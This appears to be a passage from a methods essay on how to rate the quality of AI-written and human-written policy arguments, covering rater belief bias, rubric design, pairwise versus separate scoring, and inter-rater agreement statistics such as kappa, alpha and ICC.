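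The effect is still big enough to upset a ranking. Suppose ten people rate two equally good arguments, one for the payroll tax and one against it. Eight of them oppose the tax and two support it, all of them two steps from the middle of the belief scale. With the slope from the 2024 study, the argument against the tax gains

(8 × 0.65 − 2 × 0.65) / 10 = 0.39 points,

and the argument for it loses the same amount. The gap of 0.78 is about as large as the one between a good argument and a self-contradictory one.

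Clear instructions don't seem to stop raters' beliefs from affecting their scores. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 people were asked to judge arguments by how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Their ratings still rose by 0.20 points per step of belief, or 1.2 points across the belief scale, compared with a difference of 0.68 points between good arguments and self-contradictory ones. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

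In both the 2024 and the 2025 study, raters scored good arguments above bad ones by about the same margin whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. A partisan panel may therefore rank arguments for the same conclusion in roughly the right order, even if its scores are too high or too low. The ranking becomes less reliable when the set contains arguments for both sides.

Part of the cause may be that raters check arguments they disagree with more closely. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. In a rating study, raters would then spend longer on texts they disagree with, score them lower and probably mark more errors in them. Some of those errors will be real. The plain tax argument never shows that the last increase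 caused the fall in employment, and a supporter of the tax is more likely to notice this than an opponent, so the supporter's low score may be the better one.

### The same sentences with opposite conclusions

Maybe people rate the other side's arguments lower because those arguments happened to be worse. Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment dealt with this objection, using a sample with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. On each topic, they wrote a self-contradictory argument for the left-leaning conclusion and another for the right-leaning one, out of essentially the same sentences in a different order. With the payroll tax, the pair might look like this:

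> Firms will leave for neighbouring towns. The new bus service will bring in workers. It will also help local shops. Fewer firms will mean less revenue. The city should therefore not raise its payroll tax.

> The new bus service will bring in workers. Firms will leave for neighbouring towns. Fewer firms will mean less revenue. The bus service will also help local shops. The city should therefore raise its payroll tax.

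Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. Hedrih concludes that prior beliefs drove the ratings, which seems the most likely explanation because the two groups read the same material and ranked the versions in opposite order.

It's less clear that they were unreasonable. A supporter of the tax may doubt that firms will leave but feel sure that buses will bring in workers. The sentences she believes in both versions favour the tax, so given her beliefs, the second version reaches the better-supported conclusion. An opponent with the reverse doubts would prefer the first. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues make a related point, citing a Bayesian model by Hahn and Oaksford in which prior beliefs should affect how good an argument seems.

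A researcher who wants to measure only how well the reasons support the conclusion could tell raters to assume that every stated reason is true. Supporters and opponents should then rank the two tax arguments the same way, unless they disagree about how much jobs and buses matter. If their rankings still split by party, differing beliefs about the facts would not be a good explanation.

### Measuring each rater's sensitivity to quality

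The Argument Evaluation Test, which Keith Stanovich and Richard West published in 1997, can measure how much a rater's judgments depend on the argument and how much on her own opinion. Participants judge the strength of short arguments in a conversation, and the researchers compare these judgments with the participants' own opinions and with the ratings of eight philosophy experts.

The comparison uses a regression for each participant, which finds the weights that best predict her scores from both things at once:

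score = *a* + *b* × expert rating + *c* × agreement with the conclusion.

The weight *b* measures her sensitivity to quality when agreement is held constant, and *c* measures the pull of her opinion when quality is held constant. Here are invented scores out of 100 from two raters:

| Argument | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Good, and the rater agrees with the conclusion | 80 | 85 |
| Good, but the rater disagrees | 70 | 45 |
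| Bad, but the rater agrees | 40 | 70 |
| Bad, and the rater disagrees | 30 | 30 |

If "good" and "agrees" each count as 1 and their opposites as 0, Ana's weights are 40 for quality and 10 for agreement, and Ben's are 15 and 40. The two raters would look much more alike if they had seen only the first and last arguments, where quality and agreement go together. A rater therefore has to see good arguments for conclusions she rejects and bad ones for conclusions she accepts. Real scores also contain random error, so four arguments would be far too few.

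According to Deans-Browne and colleagues, participants' beliefs predicted their ratings in Stanovich and West's study more strongly than the experts' judgments of argument quality did. A 2012 study by Thompson and Evans found the same pattern. Both studies used human-written arguments, but the same comparison would work just as well for AI-written ones. It requires asking raters one extra question per topic, before they read the argument, about how far they agree with its conclusion.

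The method depends on an unbiased standard of quality. If all eight experts opposed the payroll tax and scored the arguments against it too highly, a rater who shared their politics would appear sensitive to quality, and a fair-minded supporter would appear biased. Replacing the experts with a model doesn't solve this, since *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that model judges' prior beliefs also affect their scores. It's safer to choose experts from both sides, or to make the bad arguments from good ones, for example by deleting a necessary step, so that the difference in quality doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

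## Writing the rubric and setting up the rating task

To score argument quality, a researcher has to write the questions, choose the raters and decide what the raters will see. Research teams often don't publish their guidelines for raters. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets and found guidelines for only 32. Cooper and colleagues print their full rubric and explain most of their choices, so their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), is the main example here. IBM's researchers made the opposite choice from Cooper's team on several points.

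### Why rate critiques instead of conclusions

In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Alice proposes utilitarianism as a moral theory. Bob could reply that our reactions to the trolley problem seem to depend on more than an action's consequences, or that utilitarianism struggles when the amount of good is infinite. A rater can see that both objections are sensible without having a settled view of utilitarianism. She can also see that the first is more central and the second is easier to make watertight. If Alice had limited her theory to finite cases, the second objection would hardly matter.

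Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often accept that a particular argument is important. This observation supports their approach but doesn't test it. The approach is also limited, because a score for one critique measures only how much that critique damages the position, and a false position may have received only weak critiques. Raters also sometimes have to judge the conclusion anyway, for example if a position depends on God's existence and the critique simply denies that God exists.

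For the payroll tax, a researcher could ask raters how much weaker the argument would be if a recession had begun in the year of the last increase. Supporters and opponents of the tax are more likely to agree on that than on whether the city should raise it.

The first version of LMCA (September 2025) contains 951 critiques of 442 positions. Most of the positions came from books, magazines, blogs and forums, and models wrote 68 of them. To find hard cases, the team had models write many critiques and kept some that the best model judges disagreed on. The scores therefore can't show how good a typical AI-written critique is.

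Rating a short text takes 5 to 15 minutes. At that pace, the 1,458 ratings in the first version would have taken between 120 and 365 hours, but some of the positions are much longer and would take more time to rate.

### Seven scores or one question

LMCA's raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

| Score | What the rater asks | Meaning of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position lose if the attacked claims were false? | It would collapse |
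| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? | Completely |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's statements are true? | All of them |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out what the critique means? | Yes, precisely |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing? | All of it |
| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one point? | Yes |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? | It refutes the position and is well made |

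For dead weight, 1 is the worst possible score. The single-issue score doesn't measure quality, so a critique that raises two separate problems gets a 0 but may still be excellent.

Scoring each quality separately keeps one fault from lowering every score. If a critique makes nine wrong points and one good objection, its centrality multiplied by its strength is the same as if it had made only the good objection. The nine mistakes lower its correctness score and can also lower its overall score. A perfect refutation in an unclear, error-filled text might get 0.5 overall. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, so "most economists oppose payroll taxes" gets a 0 for strength unless the critic also gives the economists' reasons.

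IBM's researchers asked raters a single yes-or-no question about whether they would recommend an argument for a speech. Because the speaker would have to use the argument "as is", Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, expected raters to penalise typos and reward concise phrasing. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, put the same question to ten raters for each of 30,497 arguments. At ten minutes each, those roughly 300,000 judgments would take about 50,000 hours.

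Gretz and colleagues chose a yes-or-no answer because people interpret numerical scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of their ratings, and another in 81%.

But raters did not agree much when answering IBM's simple question. Gretz and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The raters agreed well on which side each argument took (0.83), so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) calls the question an extreme simplification that does not seem to improve agreement.

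The question may also work less well for AI-written arguments. They rarely contain typos or broken grammar, so raters would probably say yes to most of them and the scores would bunch near the top. Gretz and colleagues' scores for human-written arguments already lean toward the high end.

Asking about several qualities doesn't necessarily make people agree more either. Romberg and colleagues compared experts, students and crowd workers who had rated the same 304 online debate arguments. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from about 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

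| Raters | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Students | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Crowd workers | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Cogency is how well an argument's premises support its conclusion, effectiveness is how persuasive it is, and reasonableness is how much it helps resolve the dispute. Every group agreed on overall quality at least as well as on any of these three qualities. Even with fifteen narrower qualities, agreement never rose above 0.45, according to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024).

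The better reason to ask about several qualities is to find out what went wrong. A developer who wants to improve a model needs to know whether it made a sound objection to a minor claim or a failed attack on the main one, and an overall score of 0.3 could mean either.

### Four raters on approval voting

One position in LMCA favours approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. The reasons given are that the system is simple, voters can be honest without thinking about strategy, similar candidates don't split the vote, and a wider range of people will stand.

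The critique is aimed at the claim about strategy. Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C, so her most natural vote is for both A and B. But if she is sure that C will lose and worried that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, which means she still has to think strategically.

Four raters scored the critique:

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
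| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden both conclude that the position loses about a third of its force, although they seem to disagree sharply about the critique's strength. Cooper thinks the critique refutes two thirds of a claim that provides half the position's force, while Finnveden thinks it refutes nearly all of a claim that provides a third. They may simply have drawn the boundary of the attacked claim in different places, since critics rarely say exactly what they are attacking.

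This ambiguity led the team to compare only products. They keep the two separate scores because these help raters think and understand each other's ratings.

The product doesn't remove every difference. Finnveden and Oesterheld gave almost the same centrality but very different strengths, so they seem to disagree about how much damage the critique does. The range of scores narrows from 0.39 for strength to 0.13 for the product, but part of the narrowing occurs because multiplying by numbers below 1 shrinks any gap.

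Cooper and colleagues also use the product when they compare a model's scores with a person's. They take the gap between the two on each score and add the gaps up with these weights:

The rubric score is a weighted average, with weights of 0.5 for overall, 0.2 for product, 0.1 each for clarity and correctness, and 0.05 each for dead weight and single issue.

Cooper and Finnveden differ by only 0.013 on this measure. If the human's clarity score is below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, because someone who can't understand a critique can't judge its strength reliably.

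### One at a time or in pairs

Comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical because *n* arguments form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Rating 200 arguments one at a time takes 200 ratings, but comparing every pair takes 19,900 comparisons. Researchers therefore use a sample of pairs. According to *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), the Webis corpus has 13,952 pairs for its 1,271 arguments. Crowd workers compared each pair on three qualities, which accounts for the roughly 42,000 judgments mentioned earlier. Only one person judged each pair, so researchers cannot calculate how often two people would have picked the same winner.

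Toledo and colleagues tried both a yes-or-no question about individual arguments and pairwise comparisons on the same collection of arguments. Kappa, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.10 for the yes-or-no question and 0.42 for pairs. The pairwise results were also more repeatable. New judgments on 500 pairs, collected a few months later, had a correlation of 0.81 with the first round, while splitting the raters of individual arguments into two halves gave a correlation of 0.53 between the halves.

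The comparison favoured pairwise rating in several ways. The team paired only arguments whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2, which left out the closest calls. The 500 repeated pairs came from a set in which at least 70% of raters had already agreed on the winner. Each half of the individual raters also had about half as many people as a round of pairwise rating. The usual correction for this raises 0.53 to about 0.69.

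The questions differed too. In the pairwise task, raters said which argument "most people" would have preferred, not which they would recommend themselves. People with different tastes can still agree about what is popular, so these figures probably overstate how much pairwise comparison improves agreement. However, the aesthetics study also found that raters agreed more when comparing pairs.

Scoring arguments one at a time is good enough when they differ clearly in quality. Gretz and colleagues found that when two arguments' scores differed by 0.5 to 0.75, the higher-scoring argument won 90% of direct comparisons. When the scores differed by 0.25 or less, it won only 66%, even after the researchers had dropped the pairs on which raters disagreed most.

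Comparing arguments in pairs also helps with political topics. Toledo and colleagues paired only arguments on the same side, so a rater's opinion of the conclusion should affect both about equally.

But a direct comparison can make differences in tone matter more. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four language models as judges. They took the answer a judge had liked less, had another model rewrite it in an assertive tone, and asked the judge again. The rewritten answer won 35.5% of the time when the judge compared the two answers directly, and 9.0% of the time when it scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

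In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction the judge had to check, so the right verdict was a tie. Scoring the answers separately produced a tie in 85% to 93% of cases, while comparing them directly produced one in only 2% to 7%.

Some of this robustness may be insensitivity, since a judge that gives almost everything a 6 won't reward "undoubtedly" or a better reason. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), many models gave every reply the same score, and neither format matched human labels consistently better. These results are all for model judges. People who compare the plain and boosted tax arguments may call it a tie, or they may pick the more confident one because they find no other difference.

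Cooper and colleagues combine the formats. Raters score each critique separately, but by default they see the critiques of one position in sequence. Any two scores can then be compared without a separate rating task. The team uses these comparisons to test whether a model ranks critiques in the same order as the expert, and gives more weight to mistakes when the expert's scores are further apart. This seems a sensible default for AI-written policy arguments too, with direct comparisons for the arguments that are hardest to rank.

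### Crowd workers or experts

In Romberg and colleagues' comparison of experts, students and crowd workers, the experts agreed with one another most, but they had developed the quality definitions themselves. The crowd workers agreed least, yet their average scores roughly followed the experts' averages. The students agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did, but their averages had almost no relation to either other group's. Agreement within a group is therefore a poor guide to whether its scores will match another group's.

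*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) reports that crowd workers given simplified guidelines generally agreed with experts more than an earlier crowd had on the same arguments, though agreement never exceeded 0.55.

Crowd work also needs checks on attention. Gretz and colleagues hid test questions about which side an argument took, and removed anyone who got more than 20% of them wrong. That seems safe, because those questions have right answers. They also gave more weight to raters who tended to agree with others. If three raters have weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first says yes, the argument's score is

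0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.50,

where a simple average would give 0.33. When the weighted and simple averages ranked two arguments differently, a separate set of pairwise raters sided with the weighted one 59% of the time.

But those raters came from the same selected group of crowd workers, so they may share its tastes. If most of the group likes boosters, a rater who ignores boosters will agree with the others less often and lose influence. Romberg and colleagues object to excluding raters who disagree with their peers, because doing so treats a difference in perspective as an error.

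Experts are the better choice for rating argument quality, especially with AI-written text, where a fluent paragraph can hide a missing step. But they are expensive, and a small team that works together may share assumptions. Raters of persuasiveness should come from the audience the text is meant to persuade. Either way, the researcher should record what raters think of the topic. Romberg and colleagues found that only five datasets reported this.

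### What to show and what to hide

LMCA's raters see the whole position, because a critique is hard to judge without the text it criticises. They read the position fairly literally. If it is only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the critique that the first system elects more extreme candidates gets a centrality of 0, because the position doesn't include the claim that the first system is better overall.

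The instructions should also specify how much outside knowledge raters may use. One LMCA position compares selecting a deaf child through IVF with deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find this view intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. Raters had to decide whether to score the critique as it first appears or in light of those objections. They tried to balance the two, but didn't always agree on how.

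An economist rating the payroll tax argument has the same problem if she knows the research on why firms move. Cooper and colleagues have raters check logical claims as far as is practical, but empirical claims only when checking them is easy. For anything else, raters use their own credence. A policy study could limit the time raters spend looking things up, so that they all do roughly the same amount of checking.

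Rated examples can also help. Cooper and colleagues score new critiques by giving a model the rubric and rated critiques of the same position, and they report that the scores are fairly accurate. Human raters could use such examples too, as long as the good ones aren't all written in the same confident style.

LMCA's raters don't see who or what wrote a critique, or the labels the team uses to organise the data. Some early raters saw this information, until the team realised it could influence scores. Raters also score a critique before they see anyone else's ratings.

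Raters can still recognise much of the model-written text by its style, and in LMCA that style is a clue to quality. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the team wrote are nearly always strong. A rater could therefore do quite well by scoring the style. A better mix would include strong and weak texts from every source. In a study of AI-written arguments, the researcher should also hide the prompt from raters, since anyone who reads "write a confident argument" will know what to look for.

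### Separating the claims in a policy argument

A policy argument usually mixes claims about what is the case, what causes what, and what matters. Raters can't judge all of these in the same way. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, show how to separate them, using the argument "ads can be deceiving, so ads should not appear in children's programs":

| Claim | Type |
|---|---|
| Some ads can deceive. | Empirical |
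| Children are vulnerable to deception. | Empirical |
| Ads in children's programmes can harm children. | Causal |
| Removing the ads would reduce that harm. | Causal |
| Protecting children from deception outweighs the costs of removing the ads. | Value |
| Ads should not appear in children's programmes. | Policy conclusion |

The original sentence contains only the first and last of these. Chang and Chang added the rest because the conclusion doesn't follow without them. A rater can check an empirical claim against evidence, but to judge a causal claim she has to ask what would have happened otherwise. For example, even if ads harm children, removing them might not help, because children could move to less regulated platforms.

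Evidence alone can't settle a value claim, but a rater can say whether the text states it and whether the conclusion depends on it, without saying whether she shares the value. This should limit how much her politics affect the score, though she may still find an argument weak because she rejects its assumptions.

The list also shows that the argument moves from the premise that some ads can deceive to the conclusion that all of them should be banned. Chang and Chang rate the argument as weak to moderate and then write a much stronger version. Their version is stronger partly because it supplies the missing premises and partly because it claims less, saying that a restriction is justified *if* exposure predictably does harm and *if* milder controls are insufficient.

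A rubric can treat the amount of repair an argument needs as a sign of its quality, which gives raters a way to record the reasoning steps they had to add themselves.

Chang and Chang haven't tested the method on raters. Two people could easily divide the same paragraph differently and end up scoring different claims. It's probably better for the researcher to make one list of claims and give it to everyone. Her interpretation then affects every score, particularly through the unstated premises she includes, so raters need a chance to object to the list.

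The plain payroll tax argument needs at least one such addition, the causal claim that the last increase made employment fall.

### A specimen form

Trained raters use this form to score the quality of one AI-written argument at a time. The researcher fills in the claims and their types beforehand. If a claim contains a hedge, raters also write down the probability they think it expresses. The scales have five steps because raters sometimes had no concrete reason for differences of less than 0.3 in the middle of LMCA's strength scale.

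1. Before you read the argument, how far do you agree that the city should not raise its payroll tax? (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100)
2. Now read the argument. You may spend up to five minutes checking facts. How clear is its meaning? (0 = I can't tell what it claims; 50 = I can see only the general direction; 100 = it is precise.) If your answer is below 50, go to question 6.
3. Fill in the last two columns. If the list misreads the argument or leaves something out, say so.

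| Claim | Type | Chance that it is true | How much would the argument lose if it were false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office rents are lower in neighbouring towns. | Empirical | ___% | ___% |
| Employment fell over the two years after the last increase. | Empirical | ___% | ___% |
| The last increase caused that fall. | Causal, unstated | ___% | ___% |
| A new increase will make firms leave. | Causal | ___% | ___% |
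| The lost jobs will reduce revenue so much that the increase won't pay for the buses. | Causal | ___% | ___% |
| The city shouldn't raise a tax that fails to pay for its purpose. | Value, unstated | Leave blank | ___% |

4. Assume that everything the text states is true. How well does it support the conclusion? (0 = not at all; 50 = it leaves a serious gap; 100 = fully)
5. What is the most important gap, in one sentence? Don't give the text credit for reasons you supplied yourself.
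6. Whatever you think of the tax, how good is the argument overall? (0 = it gives no real support; 50 = it gives some support but has a serious flaw; 100 = it gives strong support and has no serious flaw)
7. Who do you think wrote it? (A person, an AI system, or can't tell)

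## Measuring agreement between raters

Two raters who score the same argument on the same form rarely give identical scores. Researchers summarise their agreement with a coefficient, which is usually 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The same ratings can look reliable on one coefficient and nearly random on another.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of texts that two raters score identically. With three or more raters, it can mean the share of texts on which everyone agrees or the share of matching pairs of ratings. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), three crowd workers judged whether each of 108 messages from online policy discussions was relevant to the policy. All three agreed on 84.3% of the messages. On the rest they split two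 to one, which still leaves one matching pair out of three, so about 90% of all pairs agreed.

Percent agreement makes no allowance for luck. Two people who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater said yes at random, but as often as she actually did.

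Suppose Cara and Dev each decide whether the reasons in 100 tax arguments support the conclusion well:

| | Dev: yes | Dev: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara: yes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Cara: no | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 arguments, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would say yes to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the arguments and no to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so *p*ₑ is 0.50. Kappa is therefore

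(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort the same texts into categories. For larger panels, researchers average it over all pairs of raters or use Fleiss's kappa. On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa counts scores of 4 and 5 as the same level of disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts close scores as partial agreement, so it suits ordered scores better.

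### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The researcher chooses how to count disagreement. In nominal alpha, any two different answers count as 1. In interval alpha, the count is the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Ordinal alpha also gives credit for near misses, but uses only the order of the scores.

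Cara and Dev disagree on 20% of the arguments, so *D*ₒ is 0.20. Together they gave 110 yeses and 90 noes. Two of those 200 answers drawn at random differ about 49.7% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.497, or 0.60, the same as kappa.

Alpha's main advantage is flexibility. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha works with more than two raters, with missing ratings, and with raters who contribute unequal amounts. It therefore suits crowd work, where hundreds of people may each score a few texts. A negative alpha means that raters disagree systematically.

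For simple categories, the choice between kappa and alpha may hardly matter. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion conversations, three annotators labelled beliefs, emotions and intentions. Fleiss's kappa and alpha never differed by more than 0.003, although agreement ranged from 0.62 for emotions to 0.91 for beliefs. Whether to give raters credit for near misses can make a much bigger difference.

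### The intraclass correlation

For scores on a numerical scale, such as 0 to 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It divides the variance of the scores into differences between texts, differences in how lenient the raters are, and everything else:

ICC = σ²(texts) / [σ²(texts) + σ²(raters) + σ²(rest)].

Suppose Cara scores four arguments 50, 60, 70 and 80, and Dev scores them 30, 40, 50 and 60. Their ordinary correlation is 1, because it isn't affected by Dev being 20 points stricter. That difference lowers the intraclass correlation (ICC). The arguments' average scores run from 40 to 70, with a variance of 167, and the raters' averages are 65 and 45, with a variance of 200. There is no other variation, so the ICC is 167/(167 + 200), or about 0.45.

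Another version of the ICC leaves out the variance between raters and would be 1 here. That version is right if Cara and Dev both score every argument, because Dev's strictness then doesn't affect the ranking. If each scores half of the arguments, the variance between raters should be included, because an argument scored by Dev gets 20 points less than it would have from Cara.

Cooper and colleagues instead report how far their raters' scores are from Emery Cooper's first ratings, using the weighted rubric score described earlier. The average gap was 0.139 for Oesterheld, 0.151 for Nguyen and 0.159 for Kastner, each on a different set of critiques. GPT-5, the best model they tested, had average gaps between 0.204 and 0.211 on the same sets. This measure is easy to understand but doesn't correct for chance agreement. If nearly every critique deserved a score close to 0, a rater who gave them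 all 0.1 would have a small gap without telling any of them apart.

### How far raters of arguments agree

The table collects agreement figures for arguments and related texts. The first row is the IBM question about recommending an argument for a speech.

| Task | Writer | Scale | Raters | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you recommend this argument? (Gretz and colleagues) | People | Yes or no | 10 per argument | κ = 0.12 |
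| How useful is this forecasting rationale? (Karvetski and colleagues) | People | 1 to 5 | 850 pairs of raters | κ = 0.24, correlation 0.33 |
| Which debater is more persuasive? (Robinson and colleagues) | People and AI | First, second or equal | 7 per pair | α = 0.188 |
| How confident are you in that choice? (Robinson and colleagues) | People and AI | Five points | 7 per pair | α = 0.04 |
| Which rationale is more persuasive? (Elaraby and colleagues) | AI | First, second or equal | 3 per pair | α = 0.56 |
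| Does the rationale point out weaknesses in the rejected argument? (Elaraby and colleagues) | AI | Yes or no | 3 per rationale | α = 0.82 |
| Does the rationale add anything new? (Elaraby and colleagues) | AI | Yes or no | 3 per rationale | α = 0.31 |
| Is this message relevant to the policy? (Li and colleagues) | People | Yes or no | 3 per message | Fleiss's κ = 0.55 |

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 studies in which people coded texts for a concept such as negative campaigning. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven more reliable studies and 0.28 in the other seven. The debate study's alpha of 0.188 is below even the second group's average.

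The two studies of persuasiveness got very different results, but their tasks were also very different. Elaraby's workers had passed quality checks and compared short explanations of the same choice. Robinson's raters compared excerpts from two separate debates, so they had more text to consider and more ways to judge it.

The very low alpha for confidence (0.04) isn't much of a problem. Raters reported how confident they felt, and two people can honestly give different answers even when they pick the same debater. Robinson and colleagues also used nominal alpha, which treats "confident" and "very confident" as a complete disagreement.

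### When almost every text gets the same score

High percent agreement and low kappa can occur together. Suppose Cara and Dev rate a second set of 100 arguments, nearly all of them good:

| | Both say yes | Only Cara says yes | Only Dev says yes | Both say no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Second set | 78 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 80% | 0.05 |

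In the second set, Cara and Dev each say yes 88% of the time, so they would agree on about 79% of the arguments by chance, and they actually agree on 80%. Of the 12 arguments that Cara rejects, Dev rejects only 2, about what we would expect if he had picked his rejections at random.

Li and colleagues had two models score how respectful messages were toward the groups that a policy affects. The scale had three steps: only negative statements, nothing either way, and at least one positive statement. The models gave identical scores to 92.6% of the messages, yet the ICC was only 0.294. When the researchers compared people's combined scores with a model's on a much smaller sample, exact agreement was 73.0% and the ICC was 0.041. They explain that the ICCs were low because most messages received the same score, which left little variation to measure.

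In *PerSo*, ratings of answer quality bunched so close to the top of the scale that the researchers reported averages instead of an agreement coefficient. AI-written arguments may well cause the same problem if their scores also bunch near the top.

Another response is to use a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently, such as Gwet's. For yes-or-no answers, Gwet's estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yeses. Chance agreement is then only 0.21 in Cara and Dev's second set, so the coefficient is 0.75. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) uses a version for ordered scores because two annotators gave most of a model's legal summaries the same high marks and kappa was unstable. When the annotators scored how generally the model had stated a legal issue, they gave the same score only 64.3% of the time, but Gwet's coefficient was 0.93.

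A high value of this kind shows that two raters usually give similar scores, not that they can identify the weak texts. If the purpose is to find bad arguments, the low kappa is the more useful warning. The researcher should then report the raw counts and, if possible, add more weak arguments to the set.

### Why merging scale points can lower reliability

When raters disagree on a five-point scale, it's tempting to merge some of the points. Karvetski and colleagues tried this with the forecasting rationales, using pairs of raters who had scored at least 100 of the same texts:

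| Scale | Average kappa | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Three points (1–2, 3, 4–5) | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Two points (1–3, 4–5) | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Raters agreed 68.6% of the time on the two-point scale, but a kappa of 0.12 implies that they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance.

Here is how merging can do so much damage:

| Text | Cara | Dev | Cara above 3? | Dev above 3? |
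|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | No | No |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

On a five-point scale, Cara and Dev's scores have a correlation of 0.90. On a two-point scale, the correlation and kappa both fall to 0.17. The two-point scale doesn't show that both raters scored the first text below the second, and it turns their two small differences into complete disagreements.

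Merging scale points can also help when raters use them interchangeably. If raters don't distinguish between 4 and 5, for example, combining the two removes a meaningless distinction. It's best to collect the finer scores and calculate reliability with and without merging, since scores collected on a coarser scale can't be split later.

### Why averages can be stable when single ratings are not

Suppose 60% of people find one debater more persuasive than another. Two people picked at random will make the same choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. But if 882 people each choose independently, the share who prefer the first debater will usually be within about three percentage points of 60%.

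In the debate study, each debater was part of 882 judgments. These weren't fully independent, because seven raters judged each of 126 pairs of excerpts, and one unusually bad excerpt would have affected all seven judgments of its pair. Still, the large number of judgments explains how a ranking can be stable when alpha is only 0.188.

Robinson and colleagues tested the stability of their debater ranking by computing it separately for different groups of raters. The ranking from left-leaning raters ordered 3.0% of debater pairs differently from the overall ranking, and the ranking from right-leaning raters ordered 10.8% differently. This test is too easy to pass because the overall ranking includes each group's own judgments, and left-leaning raters alone gave nearly half of all judgments.

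A fairer test, using the same figures, is how often left-leaning and right-leaning raters disagree with each other. When they order two debaters differently, at least one group must differ from the overall ranking, so they can disagree on at most 3.0 + 10.8 = 13.8% of pairs, compared with about 50% for unrelated rankings. Because no rater belongs to both groups, this is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable. It is weaker evidence about close contests, because about half the pairs match an AI version with a human, and the crowd ranked every AI version above every human.

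#### How many raters are enough?

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable an average will be. Let *r* be the correlation between two single raters, and treat it as the share of the variance in scores that raters have in common. The remaining 1 − *r* is particular to each rater. Averaging over *k* raters keeps the common part and divides the rest by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

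*R* = *r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*] = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

For the forecasting rationales, *r* was 0.33. With five raters,

*R* = (5 × 0.33) / (1 + 4 × 0.33) = 1.65 / 2.32 = 0.71.

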